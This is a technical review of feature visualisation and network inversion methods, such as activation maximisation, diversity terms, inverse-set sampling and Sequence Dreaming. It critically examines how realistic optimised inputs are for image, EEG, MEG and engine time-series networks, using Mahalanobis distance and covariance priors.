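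This disagreement is odd because both methods use the same gradient. For a squared error, the gradient of the loss is 2(f(x) − y*) ∂f/∂x, so the first step makes the largest changes where a saliency map of the output at that input would be brightest. The two can disagree if they use different starting inputs, if the gradient changes during the run, or if the maps describe inner filters instead of the output. The random start is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Siddiqui and colleagues also ran an adversarial attack that began with an existing traffic series. The attack limited every change to 0.1 and moved the forecast from −0.979 to −0.279, again mainly by changing the derivative.

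Their objective doesn't keep the second channel equal to the derivative of the first. If the traffic is 1, 2, 4, its changes are 1 and 2, but descent can set the derivative channel to 5 and −3 without changing the traffic. No real traffic could produce that input. The run does show that the forecast depends heavily on the derivative channel, which matters to anyone who might feed it faulty values, but not how traffic would have to change for the forecast to fall. To find that out, one would optimise the traffic alone and recompute its derivative at every step.

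*TSViz* also provides too little evidence for the claim about "main" sources, because it reports a single run for each network and doesn't rank the patterns that appear. To test faithfulness, Siddiqui and colleagues set the weights of selected filters in the forecaster to zero. Removing the most influential filter in the third layer raised the mean squared error from 0.0016 to 0.130, while removing the least influential left it unchanged. This supports the scores they use to rank filters, but inverse optimisation doesn't use those scores. One could test inverse optimisation by repeating the anomaly run from a hundred random starts and counting how often the spikes fall in each channel.

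### Variation in the data and sensitivity of the network

A mode of variation is a pattern in how the parts of an input change together. In a record of hourly temperatures, for example, neighbouring readings tend to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such patterns in a dataset and ranks them by how much the data vary along each one. PCA doesn't use a network, so the patterns it ranks highest may not be the ones a network responds to most strongly.

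Suppose that x₁ and x₂ vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and that the network's output is x₂. The first principal component is x₁, which accounts for 99% of the variance. The gradient of the output is (0, 1), so optimisation changes only x₂. For example, optimising from (3, 0) towards an output of 2 ends at (3, 2). The main mode of the data, x₁, correctly stays unchanged because the output does not depend on it.

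The result is more misleading if the network uses both inputs. If the output is 0.2x₁ + x₂, then over natural inputs x₁ contributes 0.2² × 10² = 4 to the output's variance and x₂ contributes 1, so x₁ accounts for four-fifths of the variance. But the gradient is (0.2, 1), so optimisation changes x₂ five times as much as x₁. Someone who used the optimised input to identify the main source of variation would wrongly pick x₂.

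How much descent changes an input also depends on the input's units. Dividing x₁ by 10, so that both inputs have a standard deviation of 1, turns the gradient into (2, 1), and x₁ then changes twice as much as x₂. Descent would likewise change pressure by a different amount in pascals than in bars, so comparing channels makes sense only if they have a common scale.

Correlated inputs raise a further difficulty. Let the output be x₂ again, but let x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8. When x₂ is higher by 1 in the data, x₁ is higher by 8 on average. Plain optimisation raises x₂ alone, so the result lacks exactly the joint change that the word "mode" refers to. A prior can put it back. If C is the covariance matrix of the data and w holds the network's weights, the score

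w·x − ½ xᵀC⁻¹x

has its peak at x* = Cw, which here is (8, 1). This is a good picture of natural inputs with a high output. The 8, however, comes entirely from the prior, because the network gives x₁ no weight. The squared-length penalty gives (0, 1) instead, which describes the network correctly and resembles the data less.

### Ranking directions by their effect

For a linear map with several outputs, the singular value decomposition gives a ranked list of the directions to which the outputs are sensitive. It writes the map as

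W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns v_i of V are orthogonal directions in the input, and the columns u_i of U are directions in the output. A step of length 1 along v_i moves the output by σ_i, the i-th singular value, along u_i.

Take a map with two outputs, 2x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A step of length 1 in the direction of (1, 1) moves the output by 2.83, and a step of the same length in the direction of (1, −1) moves it by 1.41. The main mode of sensitivity is therefore (1, 1).

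An optimised input need not reflect that order. The only input that gives the outputs (4, 4) is (3, −1), which is 1 × (1, 1) plus 2 × (1, −1). The input must move twice as far along the weaker direction because the outputs respond to it half as strongly. Early in the run, however, the input moves further along the stronger direction. With a step size of 0.05, the first step of descent from (0, 0) leads to (1.2, 0.4), which is 0.8 × (1, 1) plus 0.4 × (1, −1). A pattern's prominence therefore depends on the wanted output and on when the run stops, as well as on the network's sensitivity.

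Very weak directions also make inversion unstable. If σ_i is 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the target output along u_i shifts the recovered input by 10 along v_i. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) therefore treats regularisation, such as a penalty on the input, as necessary for stable inversion. Its lifted method solves for the activations of every layer as well as the input, seeking values consistent with the network's layers and with an output that may contain noise. The method has a convergence proof that does not require differentiable activation functions. But a penalty that stabilises the weak directions also shrinks them in the recovered input, which affects the modes a viewer sees.

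*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) studies linear networks with several layers, and takes its "modes of variation" from the singular vectors of the correlations between inputs and wanted outputs. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that such networks learn the main modes, those with larger singular values, sooner. These results don't clearly support the claim in *TSViz*, because the 2013 analysis assumes uncorrelated inputs with equal variances. C is then the identity matrix, so Cw equals w and the pattern in the data matches the pattern in the weights. Time series are far from meeting that assumption, since neighbouring steps usually have similar values.

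In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian J(x) takes the place of the matrix W for small changes around an input x, and it varies with x. It holds the rate of change of every output with respect to every input. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports the Jacobian's singular values for the internal representation of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. Typically only 10 to 15 singular values were clearly above zero, so nearly all possible small changes to a given photograph had almost no effect on the representation.

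Other networks spread their sensitivity more evenly. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compared four vision models and found that one of them, Barlow Twins, had a nearly flat spectrum. It responded about equally strongly in all the directions tested, so it had no main mode of sensitivity to find. The paper also distinguishes the Jacobian from the covariance of a model's representations across a dataset, which describes how the representations spread out, not how they respond to a change in the input.

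The anomaly detector in *TSViz* has only one output that matters, the anomaly probability. The Jacobian of a single output has one row, which is the gradient, and therefore one direction at any given input. A ranking has to come from many inputs. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) shows how to build one for a model of particle-physics data. It collects the Jacobians J_i for 8,000 events and averages them as

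M = (1/n) Σ_i J_iᵀ J_i

The eigenvectors of M are directions, ranked by their average effect on the output. Each direction's eigenvalue, divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, is its share of the total sensitivity. The analysis keeps a direction only if it appears again in a separate set of events. These directions are in the model's activation space, but the same calculation works for raw inputs.

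For the anomaly detector, M would be a 150 × 150 matrix, and it might not produce a short list of strong directions. A spike can occur at any of 50 steps in temperature or torque, so a hundred directions could be about equally strong, although a person would describe them all as "a spike". A few optimised sequences would convey the idea of a spike faster than the matrix would.

### Finding the separate facets of one target

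Ranked directions describe small changes around known inputs. A neuron may also respond to separate kinds of input, and no small change turns one kind into another. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) calls these kinds facets. The "grocery store" output of CaffeNet has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop front seen from the car park. One run of activation maximisation produces an image of one facet, or a jumble of pieces from several.

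The simplest way to look for other facets is to restart from new random inputs, but this often gives the same picture again, as it did for most of Erhan and colleagues' nine starts. Agreement between restarts is weak evidence that there is only one facet. Nguyen and colleagues started some runs for the "bell pepper" output from photographs of stuffed or cut-open peppers, and ascent turned them into whole peppers. The network may never have learnt to associate stuffing with the class, or ascent may reach whole peppers from a wider range of starts because they are more common in the training data, and restarts alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

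*Feature Visualization* takes another route, which is to optimise several images together and reward them for being different. For each image, it computes

G_ij = Σ_p A_i(p) A_j(p)

where A_i(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. G records which channels are active together but not where in the image, so moving an object sideways hardly counts as a difference. The diversity term for a set of images m, n, … is

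D = − Σ_m Σ_{n≠m} (G_m · G_n) / ( ‖G_m‖ ‖G_n‖ )

and the optimiser maximises D along with the activations.

In one case, optimising a diverse set of images corrected a wrong interpretation of a neuron. A single optimised image, with two eyes and downward curves, suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which pointed to fur texture instead. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. But the diversity term rewards any difference between images, whether or not it is meaningful. *Feature Visualization* reports that the term can make unrelated details such as eyes appear, and that it did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls for a neuron that responds to balls.

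Nguyen and colleagues find a class's facets by clustering its training images. For a class such as bell peppers, they take all of the roughly 1,300 training images and record the 4,096 activations each produces in a late layer of CaffeNet. They reduce each image's activations to 50 numbers with PCA and then to two with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a map. A clustering algorithm divides the map into ten groups. For each group, they average the 15 images nearest its centre and start ascent from that blurred average instead of from noise.

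The ten pictures for bell peppers include a single red one on white, several red ones together, and green ones on the plant. For cinemas, the method produced rows of seats and the outside of the building by day and by night. The facets also showed some odd associations. One "fishing reel" run started from a picture of a fish, and ascent added more fish instead of reels. Some of the "grocery store" pictures scored higher for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store", probably because training photographs in that class show rows of fruit.

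For neurons inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images that activated each neuron most. They saw no clear facets in the first two layers and increasingly different ones from the third layer upwards. One neuron in the sixth layer gave a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver, and its top images also included whales and sharks. The neuron may represent "something underwater", or ten clusters may have been too few to separate the animals. Two other visualisation methods did not settle which explanation was right.

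Every run starts from an average of real photographs, so the facets could come from the dataset rather than the network. Some evidence counts against this. Ascent sometimes ended far from its starting point, as with the stuffed peppers, and when Nguyen and colleagues started from a blend of photographs from two clusters, it usually produced one facet or the other rather than a hybrid. But the method can't show how many facets a neuron has, because the user sets the number of clusters by hand and each cluster gives one picture. Nguyen and colleagues leave finding the true number as an open problem.

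### Sampling the inputs that give the same response

Instead of looking for peaks, one can ask for all the inputs that produce a given level of activation. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, define a neuron's inverse set as the natural-looking inputs x for which

z₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ z₂

where f is the neuron's activation. Leaving aside the requirement to look natural, the inverse set of a linear neuron with weights (3, 4), for activations between 9 and 11, is a strip around the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. For a deep network there is no such formula, so they draw samples that are as far apart as possible. With an image generator G, its codes c_i and an encoder E made of the first layers of a classifier, they maximise

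Σ_{i,j} ‖ E(G(c_i)) − E(G(c_j)) ‖²

subject to every image staying within the chosen range. They stop as soon as the first ten images are in the range. Further gradient steps push new images away from the earlier ones, and they keep those that remain inside until they have 500.

Samples from one activation range all produce nearly the same response, so their differences mostly show what can change without affecting it much. For the "toilet paper" output of CaffeNet, the samples include loose rolls and packets with various labels. Seeing what raises or lowers the response requires comparing samples from different ranges. Images with high activations for "volcano" contained more lava and smoke than those with low ones. For a neuron known as a face detector, samples with activations between 170 and 200 were mostly human faces, while dogs' faces appeared between 260 and 300. Simply maximising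 the activation would favour the dogs' faces and could miss the human ones.

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán report that their samples are more varied than those of PPGN, the earlier generator method. For three classes, the average distance between samples was 5.58, 6.00 and 5.83, compared with 4.82, 4.99 and 4.79 for PPGN. Part of this advantage is due to measuring distance with the same encoder that the method uses to push samples apart. The spread also doesn't measure how common each kind of image is. Pushing samples apart over-represents unusual images, which helps to map the limits of the set but not to find its main modes.

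A trained inversion network produces varied inputs without a new search for each one. Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, train a generator against a fixed classifier with a loss in four parts:

L = α L_KL + β L_CE + γ L_cos + δ L_orth

The first two parts of the loss make the classifier's output match the wanted probabilities and label. The other two penalise generated images whose features inside the classifier resemble one another. The method also hides the label in a random vector, because a generator that receives the label directly tends to produce less varied images.

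Suhail and colleagues tested this on four sets of small images, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. To analyse the features, they trained the generator until the classifier gave the intended label to more than 95% of the generated images. At one setting of the loss, a t-SNE map showed two clusters for each class. Increasing γ, the weight on the similarity penalty, produced more clusters, so the number of apparent modes depends partly on γ. The images also looked unlike anything in the training data, which the researchers take as a warning against using such classifiers where safety matters.

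*TIE* (2025) includes a similar generator in the classifier's training to supply varied examples of outliers. This may help the classifier detect unfamiliar inputs, but the classifier and generator then change together, so the images no longer show what an ordinarily trained network has learnt.

*Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that need no generator. The first starts from random images and uses the Jacobian in a root-finding algorithm to look for an input that gives the desired class probabilities. The second works backwards through the layers. It converts the probabilities into scores, undoes each activation function, and solves each layer's linear equations with singular values, discarding the smallest ones for stability. At every layer, it adds a random vector from the null space of that layer's weights.

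They applied the backward method to networks of one, two and six layers, and the root-finding method to two vision transformers, all trained or fine-tuned on handwritten digits. Every image they show received a probability of at least 0.9 for the chosen digit. The images for the one-layer network looked somewhat like digits, but the others looked like random noise, even those for a transformer with 99.8% accuracy on real digits.

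The backward method generates only some of the inputs that produce a given output, though Pattichis and colleagues describe it as generating all of them. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but their formula allows only one choice of that number. Much of the variety in their images comes from the null space, which consists of changes that don't affect the network's output. An unrestricted sample of these images therefore reveals the network's blind spots, but anyone looking for its main modes of sensitivity will mostly see noise.

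### Neurons or latents as targets

A target that shows several facets may be badly chosen. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron whose diverse images contain cats, foxes and cars, and suggests that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. *ADAPT* (2026), which optimises text prompts, gives the usual explanation for language models. Researchers think these models represent far more features than they have neurons in a layer, by using overlapping directions that do not line up with single neurons. Sparse autoencoders try to recover those directions, so we might expect clearer pictures from their latents than from neurons.

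Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compare the two kinds of target in a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. This generator works in steps, and the same latent can behave differently at different steps. For each latent, they therefore find up to three steps at which it is most often among the 20 most active latents, and make separate images for each step. They optimise the compressed version of the image that the generator works on, for 100 optimisation steps.

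Most of the channels gave unclear results. The optimised images for channel 25 mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and its dataset examples were dogs, cats and bears. The latents shown were clearer. One gave a human figure at two of its three steps, and others gave roses, cables and waterfall foam. Latent 9984 produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, at every step and from every starting point. Its dataset examples had no object in common, and their shared diagonal was hard to notice without the optimised images.

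In their comparison of starts, every run collapsed into noise unless it began from a steered image, which the generator produces while the target is artificially strengthened. The final picture might therefore merely repeat what was in the start. This seems unlikely for latent 9984, because the steered images were greyish and had no consistent diagonal. The influence of the prior is harder to rule out. Latent 14 gave a muddy, crowd-like texture with weak regularisation and a clear cable with stronger regularisation. Its dataset examples support the cable, but without them a user would not know which picture to believe.

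The comparison is also less controlled than Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest when they attribute any difference to the autoencoder, because they tuned the two variants separately, with different penalties and steering ten times as strong for latents. They judged the pictures by eye, in one layer of one model. Strong activations did not guarantee clear pictures, since channel 25 reached 14.3, well above its normal range of 3 to 5, and still showed a mixture.

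They accept that a latent may itself have several facets. Even if each latent had only one, a gallery of an autoencoder's latents, which can number in the thousands, would not show which affect the output most. The neutrino study computes its matrix M in the same coordinates as its sparse autoencoder, so the latents' directions can be compared with those that most affect a prediction.

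## Why are realistic time series hard to produce?

Researchers made much of their progress with images by looking at the results. If an image meant to show a bell pepper looks like static, they can tell at once that the prior is too weak. Most people can't check a plot of a brain recording or an engine's vibration this way, because natural signals also look like irregular wiggles to them. Even specialists misread these signals. *Automatic Detection and Classification of Epileptic Seizures from EEG Data* (Statsenko, Babushkin and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that around 25% of patients receive a wrong diagnosis of epilepsy because someone read too much into harmless features of their electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

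There has also been less work on signals. Shickel and Rashidi (2020) note in *Sequential Interpretability*, a review of methods for sequences, that most interpretability research had concentrated on images. Most of the sequence studies they describe under "maximum activation" searched real data for maximally activating examples. They describe only two groups that used gradients to generate inputs, one working on genetic sequences and the other developing *TSViz*.

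Time series also have to meet conditions that gradient ascent does not enforce. Neighbouring points depend on one another. A person's weight today is close to yesterday's, but ascent adjusts each day's value separately and can easily produce a jump of several kilograms overnight. Channels also constrain one another, as the traffic and its derivative do in the *TSViz* forecaster. In data from a sleep tracker, the hours of light sleep, deep sleep and wakefulness have to fit between going to bed and getting up.

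These problems get worse as the series gets longer. Ellis, Miller and Calhoun (2022), in *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features*, point out that two earlier studies had optimised time series of only about 30 points, while EEG samples have hundreds or thousands. They report that these methods had not worked well at EEG lengths. One likely reason is that small effects add up, which also produces static in images. The same slight change to every point can have a hundred times as much effect in a series of 3,000 points as in one of 30, and still be too small to see in a plot.

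Ellis and colleagues also distinguish resting EEG from signals with regularly repeated waveforms, such as heartbeats. A reader can compare an optimised heartbeat with a standard one, but resting EEG has no standard waveform to compare with.

### A penalty for a weight-loss predictor

*Cross-modal Recurrent Models for Weight Objective Prediction from Multimodal Time-series Data* (Veličković, Karazija and colleagues, 2017) used the simplest prior, a penalty on squared length. Its recurrent network predicts whether someone will reach a weight goal. The data are 18,036 sequences from scales and fitness trackers, each at least ten consecutive days long, with ten readings a day covering weight, steps and various aspects of sleep. The best network was right about 80% of the time.

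To see what made the network confident, they maximised

c(x) − 5‖x‖²

where c(x) is the network's output for the sequence x. They started from zero, which in their standardised data means an average value for every reading. For a goal of losing 4 kg, the ten-day sequence that maximised confidence in success had falling weight and rising steps, and the one for failure had the opposite trends. The network was also more confident of success when the person fell asleep sooner after going to bed. Veličković and colleagues suggest that people who lie awake for longer may snack more in the evening, which the trackers don't record.

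This hypothesis is reasonable, but the labels are also consistent with another. A sequence counted as a failure if the person stopped recording their weight or set an easier goal, so people who are slow to fall asleep may instead be more likely to stop recording.

The penalty was also very strong. The network's last unit is a sigmoid, so its output lies between 0 and 1 and ascent can raise it by at most 1. If Veličković and colleagues applied the formula as written, 5‖x‖² must stay below 1, since otherwise the starting point would score higher. Spread over 100 readings, a squared length of 0.2 allows a typical change of only 0.045 standard deviations. The result avoids wild values because it stays this close to the average. The network is probably almost linear over such short distances. If so, the best input is g/10, where g is the gradient at the start, and this is a scaled-down saliency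 map for an average person.

Veličković and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to discourage large day-to-day variances. However, it does not favour smoothness in sequences or images, so any smoothness must come from the network or the starting input.

### A realistic start for brain recordings

Kostas, Pang and Rudzicz (2019), in *Machine learning for MEG during speech tasks*, tried to make the starting input itself realistic. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, with recordings from 92 people aged 4 to 18 speaking on cue. Each trial lasted 3.5 seconds, with 151 sensors sampled 200 times a second. Their convolutional network distinguished children under 10 from older ones with 95% accuracy on people not included in the training data.

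In brain recordings, slow waves are generally stronger than fast ones. Kostas and colleagues therefore started from random signals whose power falls as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so that a 20 Hz wave has half the power of a 10 Hz wave. They also used a squared-length penalty. The update in their paper is

x ← 0.2 ( x + ∂/∂x [ a(x) − 0.05 Σ x_i² ] )

with the gradient rescaled at each step to a root mean square of 1. A run could last up to 10,000 steps.

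They avoided part of the channel problem by splitting the network in two. In one set of runs, they searched for the pattern of sensor strengths that most excited each spatial component (a learnt combination of sensors). In the other, they started after the sensors had been combined and optimised the components' signals for each age group. The power of these signals was concentrated between about 0 and 14 Hz for the younger group and between 15 and 22 Hz for the older group.

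The signals also contained oddly distributed high-frequency activity. This is unsurprising, because nothing in the objective keeps the spectrum close to 1/f once ascent begins. The update as printed also nearly erases the initial signal, since it multiplies the old signal by 0.2 at every step, leaving 0.03% after five steps. Kostas and colleagues may have used a gentler rule in their software, but a realistic initial signal would still not ensure a realistic result. They suggest adding a penalty for departures from 1/f.

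The timing of the signals was a more serious problem. In real trials, the activity changed markedly after the cue to speak, but the optimised signals looked much the same throughout. A network that had learnt nothing about speech, and relied instead on some resting rhythm that changes with age, could have produced the same result.

Kostas and colleagues checked this with real recordings. The network correctly classified 15 of 26 recordings made before the tasks, and 23 of 26 trials from the tasks after the researchers subtracted each person's average resting activity. This comparison favours the trials, because the researchers had picked ones that the network already classified correctly and with high confidence. In a second, more convincing test, covering the moment of the cue with noise weakened the correct prediction immediately, while covering the ends of the trial had no effect until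 the noise reached about 250 milliseconds. So the network did use the activity around the cue, although the optimised signals did not show it.

Convolution probably explains part of this failure. The network applies the same temporal weights at every moment, so a rhythm that raises the output at one moment often raises it at others. Ascent therefore adds the rhythm throughout the series. The scattered pieces of bell pepper in optimised images may have a similar cause.

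### Optimising the frequencies

Another early remedy is to change the signal's frequency content instead of its individual points. Ellis, Sendi, Miller and Calhoun (2021) altered the frequency content of an EEG sample to maximise the activation for a chosen class, then converted the result back into a signal. Schlegel, Keim and Sutter tried this method on engine recordings in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series* (2024) and found the results visually appealing but too periodic.

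A method that builds a series from waves produces periodic patterns easily because each wave runs through the whole series. A steady oscillation needs only one wave, while a single spike in a series of 500 points needs every available frequency at equal strength, with all the peaks lined up at the same moment. A search that adjusts the strength of a few waves will therefore find periodic patterns much sooner than brief events.

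The preference for periodic signals must come from how a method scales, groups or restricts the waves, because using waves as coordinates isn't enough to cause it. If all waves have the same scale, a plain gradient step on the waves changes the signal exactly as a step on the points does, because the Fourier transform only rotates the axes. Schlegel and colleagues suggest wavelets as a future alternative. A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation, so it has a position in time as well as a frequency, and adding one to a signal doesn't affect distant points.

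Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that the 2021 method does not show which features in time matter most. In their 2022 study, they stopped generating inputs and designed a network whose weights they could interpret directly. It classifies 30-second EEG samples by sleep stage, and each filter in its first layer has 200 weights, which span two seconds and form a waveform when plotted in order. The researchers then set 25 neighbouring weights to zero at a time and measured how much classification worsened. This approach avoids the problem of producing realistic inputs because it doesn't generate any. However, it requires a specially designed network and shows only the first layer.

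Statsenko and colleagues trained their seizure classifiers on frequencies from the start. They cut the EEG into one-second windows and converted each into an array of 21 electrodes, 8 time steps and 33 frequencies. They then used activation maximisation to produce an array of the same shape for each class, averaged over 100 runs. They interpret these arrays as showing EEG patterns specific to eight types of seizure.

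An optimised array of this kind may not correspond to any possible signal. Each of the eight time steps describes 64 of the window's 250 points, so the steps must overlap. Neighbouring steps therefore share data and constrain each other, but ascent can change them independently. Averaging the runs also removes differences between them. If half emphasised one rhythm and half another, the average would contain both.

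### Sequence Dreaming

Schlegel and colleagues combined many of these ideas in a method they call Sequence Dreaming. It handles series with a single channel and minimises

|S(x) − S_T|² / |S_T|² + λ_α ‖x‖_α^α + λ_β TV(x, β) + λ_sm SM(x)

where S(x) is the score of the chosen class and S_T is the score the researcher wants.

The first term is the error relative to the wanted score, S_T. It is 0.01 when x misses a score of 10 by 1 or a score of 100 by 10. Because this term targets a specific score, the method is inverse optimisation even when the aim is a very high activation, in which case S_T is two or three times the average activation in the training data. There is no reward for going past S_T, which limits how extreme the series becomes.

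The second term keeps the values within a range. It adds up |x_i|^α, with α between 4 and 6. At α = 6, a value of 0.5 adds 0.016 to the sum and a value of 2 adds 64, so the term hardly affects moderate values but strongly discourages large ones.

The last two terms both penalise differences between neighbouring points:

TV(x, β) = Σ (x_{i+1} − x_i)^β

SM(x) = (1/(m−1)) Σ |x_{i+1} − x_i|

where m is the number of points. With β = 2, total variation mainly penalises sudden jumps. A rise from 0 to 1 costs 1 if it happens in a single step, but only 0.1 if it happens in ten equal steps. SM gives both the same cost, and dividing by the length makes its strength comparable between short and long series.

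The two terms add up the same local differences, so they are less distinct than has been claimed. Schlegel and colleagues argue that they complement each other, with TV acting on individual points and SM on the series as a whole. At β = 1, which their search includes, the TV formula as printed reduces to the last value minus the first, because every other value cancels. If the software takes absolute values, as it presumably does, TV at this setting is SM multiplied by m − 1. Neither term would detect a smooth rhythm of the wrong frequency.

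Some of the smoothing happens outside the loss. The method repeatedly applies a Gaussian blur with a width σ of 3 to 6 points, which replaces each point with a weighted average of its neighbours. A blur with σ = 3 keeps about 93% of the height of a wave that repeats every 50 points, but only 17% of one that repeats every 10 points. As with images, this removes real detail along with the noise. The method also clips values to a permitted range, and adds random noise when progress stalls or the activation is about to overshoot.

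The search usually starts from a natural input. Schlegel and colleagues plot the activations of the training data on a two-dimensional PCA map, where the user can choose a region of interest. In most cases they recommend starting from the training series whose activations are closest to the average. Sequence Dreaming then reshapes that series. Features of any starting input that neither the network nor the priors act on will remain in the result.

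The user also has to choose the step size, number of steps, α, β, σ and three penalty strengths. Schlegel and colleagues choose these settings by grid search and describe the method as highly sensitive to them.

### The FordA experiment

The experiments tested the method on FordA, a standard dataset for detecting anomalies in car engines. It contains 3,601 training series and 1,320 test series, each with 500 points and one of two labels. The network was a ResNet, a convolutional network with connections that skip over layers. It reached 99% accuracy on the training data and 95% on the test data.

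They made two versions of each class with Sequence Dreaming, one aimed at the centre of the class's activations and one at a high activation. They compared these with results from the 2021 frequency method, gradient ascent with smoothing but no penalties, and an earlier version of the loss without SM. By eye, the earlier loss gave somewhat noisy series, particularly for the second class, while Sequence Dreaming gave smooth ones that differed clearly between the classes.

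Since appearance proves little here, they also measured the Mahalanobis distance. This is a distance from the average of a dataset that takes account of how the data vary:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here μ is the average and C is the covariance matrix. In one dimension, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. In the network's activations, the distances were:

| Series | Class 0 | Class 1 |
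|---|---|---|
| Training data, nearest to furthest | 0.11–5.18 | 0.10–4.61 |
| Frequency method of 2021 | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Ascent with smoothing, no penalties | 13.86 | 137.74 |
| Earlier loss without SM | 3.92 | 3.54 |
| Sequence Dreaming, centre | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Sequence Dreaming, high activation | 8.41 | 3.53 |

The centred series from Sequence Dreaming are well inside the range of the training data. The high-activation series for class 0 lies beyond every training series, as its objective was designed to produce, but the one for class 1 is no more extreme than the series produced with the earlier loss.

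These results are weak evidence that the series are realistic. Schlegel and colleagues describe the activations as the classifier's scores before the softmax. The loss pushes the chosen class's score towards a value they selected, so a small distance mostly confirms that the optimiser got the score close to that value.

The same measurement on the 500 raw points gave a very different result. The furthest training series were at distances of 55.53 for class 0 and 33.88 for class 1. The frequency method gave 23,842 for class 0 and 54.34 for class 1, with the class 1 result just outside the data. The distances for the other methods reached the millions, and Sequence Dreaming produced no series within the range of the data. A series can therefore look typical in activation space while lying far from the data in input space.

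### Why the distance punishes roughness

Two neighbouring points are enough to show how such large distances arise. Suppose that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.99. Their covariance matrix then has a variance of 1.99 along the direction (1, 1), where both points move together, and 0.01 along (1, −1), where they move apart. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared length of 2, but their distances are

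d(1, 1) = √(2/1.99) = 1.0

d(1, −1) = √(2/0.01) = 14.1

In both cases, each point is only one standard deviation from its average. The second input is still far from the data because neighbouring points in the data hardly ever move in opposite directions.

For a long series whose correlations depend only on how far apart two points are, there is a useful approximation:

d² ≈ Σ_k |X_k|² / P_k

where X_k is the strength of wave k in the series, after subtracting the average, and P_k is that wave's average power in the data. If a fast wave usually has a power of 0.0001, any power the optimiser adds at that frequency counts 10,000 times over. This also shows why frequency methods have an advantage on this test, as Schlegel and colleagues recognise. A method that keeps every wave close to its usual strength will score well wherever it places the peaks. The approximation ignores phases, so it can't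 distinguish a sharp event from the same waves scattered at random.

A small distance doesn't guarantee that a series is realistic either, because the average series has a distance of zero. As with images, typical samples lie far from the average, at a distance of about √500 ≈ 22 for series of 500 points.

### Did the network learn abstract patterns?

Schlegel and colleagues suggest that Sequence Dreaming's large distances in input space mean the network has learnt more abstract patterns than the frequency method can reveal. They also say the network may have memorised certain values.

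The two-point example gives a simpler explanation. Take a network whose output is just x₁, so it has learnt nothing abstract. Ascent from (0, 0) to an output of 1 ends at (1, 0), which has a Mahalanobis distance of 7.1. The input (1, 0.99) gives the same output at a distance of 1. The optimised input is unusual because ascent changed one point without changing its neighbour, which would happen however simple or abstract the network's pattern was. The distance is calculated without the network, so by itself it can't show what the network has learnt. Memorisation also fits poorly with 95% accuracy on series that were not in the training data.

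Roughness alone does not account for distances in the millions, though. In a 500-point series where each point depends on the one before it with a correlation of 0.99, adding random jitter of a tenth of a standard deviation to every point raises the typical distance from about 22 to 32, and jitter of a full standard deviation raises it to about 220. To reach the millions, the optimised series must have moved in directions along which the training data barely vary.

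One possible direction is the average level. Researchers often standardise benchmark series one by one, so that each has a mean of zero. If FordA's series were standardised this way, their means differ only by rounding errors. Raising all 500 points by 0.1 would move a series by 0.1 × √500 ≈ 2.2 along a direction where the standard deviation might be 0.0000001. That is a distance of about 22 million standard deviations, though the change would be barely visible in a plot. A frequency method that left the mean unchanged would avoid this problem. Very fast waves could be another such direction if the recordings contain almost none.

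Someone could test these explanations by subtracting the optimised series' mean, reducing any wave that is much stronger than in the training data, and running the network again. If the class score hardly changes, the unnatural part was a by-product of the search, but if the score falls sharply, the network depends on something that natural series don't contain.

### Using the data's own correlations as the prior

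The Mahalanobis distance can also serve as a penalty during the search. Subtracting half its square from the activation gives the score that produced Cw in the earlier example of correlated inputs. The covariance matrix C can describe links between channels as well as between neighbouring points. If one channel is the derivative of another, any input that breaks this relationship has a very large distance, so the penalty steers the search away from it.

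The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For series of 500 points it has 125,250 distinct entries, and FordA has only 3,601 training series to estimate them from. A single MEG trial in the study by Kostas and colleagues has 151 × 700 = 105,700 values, so its covariance matrix would have more than five billion distinct entries. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every variance on the diagonal. In the two-point example, adding 0.01 reduces the distance of (1, −1) from 14.1 to 10. The added constant stops poorly measured directions from dominating the distance, but it also weakens the penalty for breaking exact rules such as the one for derivatives.

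A covariance matrix treats the data as Gaussian, while a generative model can learn more complicated structure. *Invertible Networks* describes networks in which every layer can also run backwards, so that each output leads back to one input. Training by maximum likelihood turns such a network into a generative model. If f converts a signal x into noise with a known distribution p_z, the probability density of the signal follows from

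log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J is the Jacobian of f. This has a gradient with respect to x, so it can take the place of the hand-made penalties in activation maximisation.

As with images, the single best series would not be typical even with a perfect p(x). One example is a network that outputs only the 250th point of a 500-point series in which neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.99. With the Gaussian penalty, the best input is a single peak at that point, falling to half its height 69 points away on either side. This input lacks the ordinary variation of natural series, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1, compared with about 22 for a typical series.

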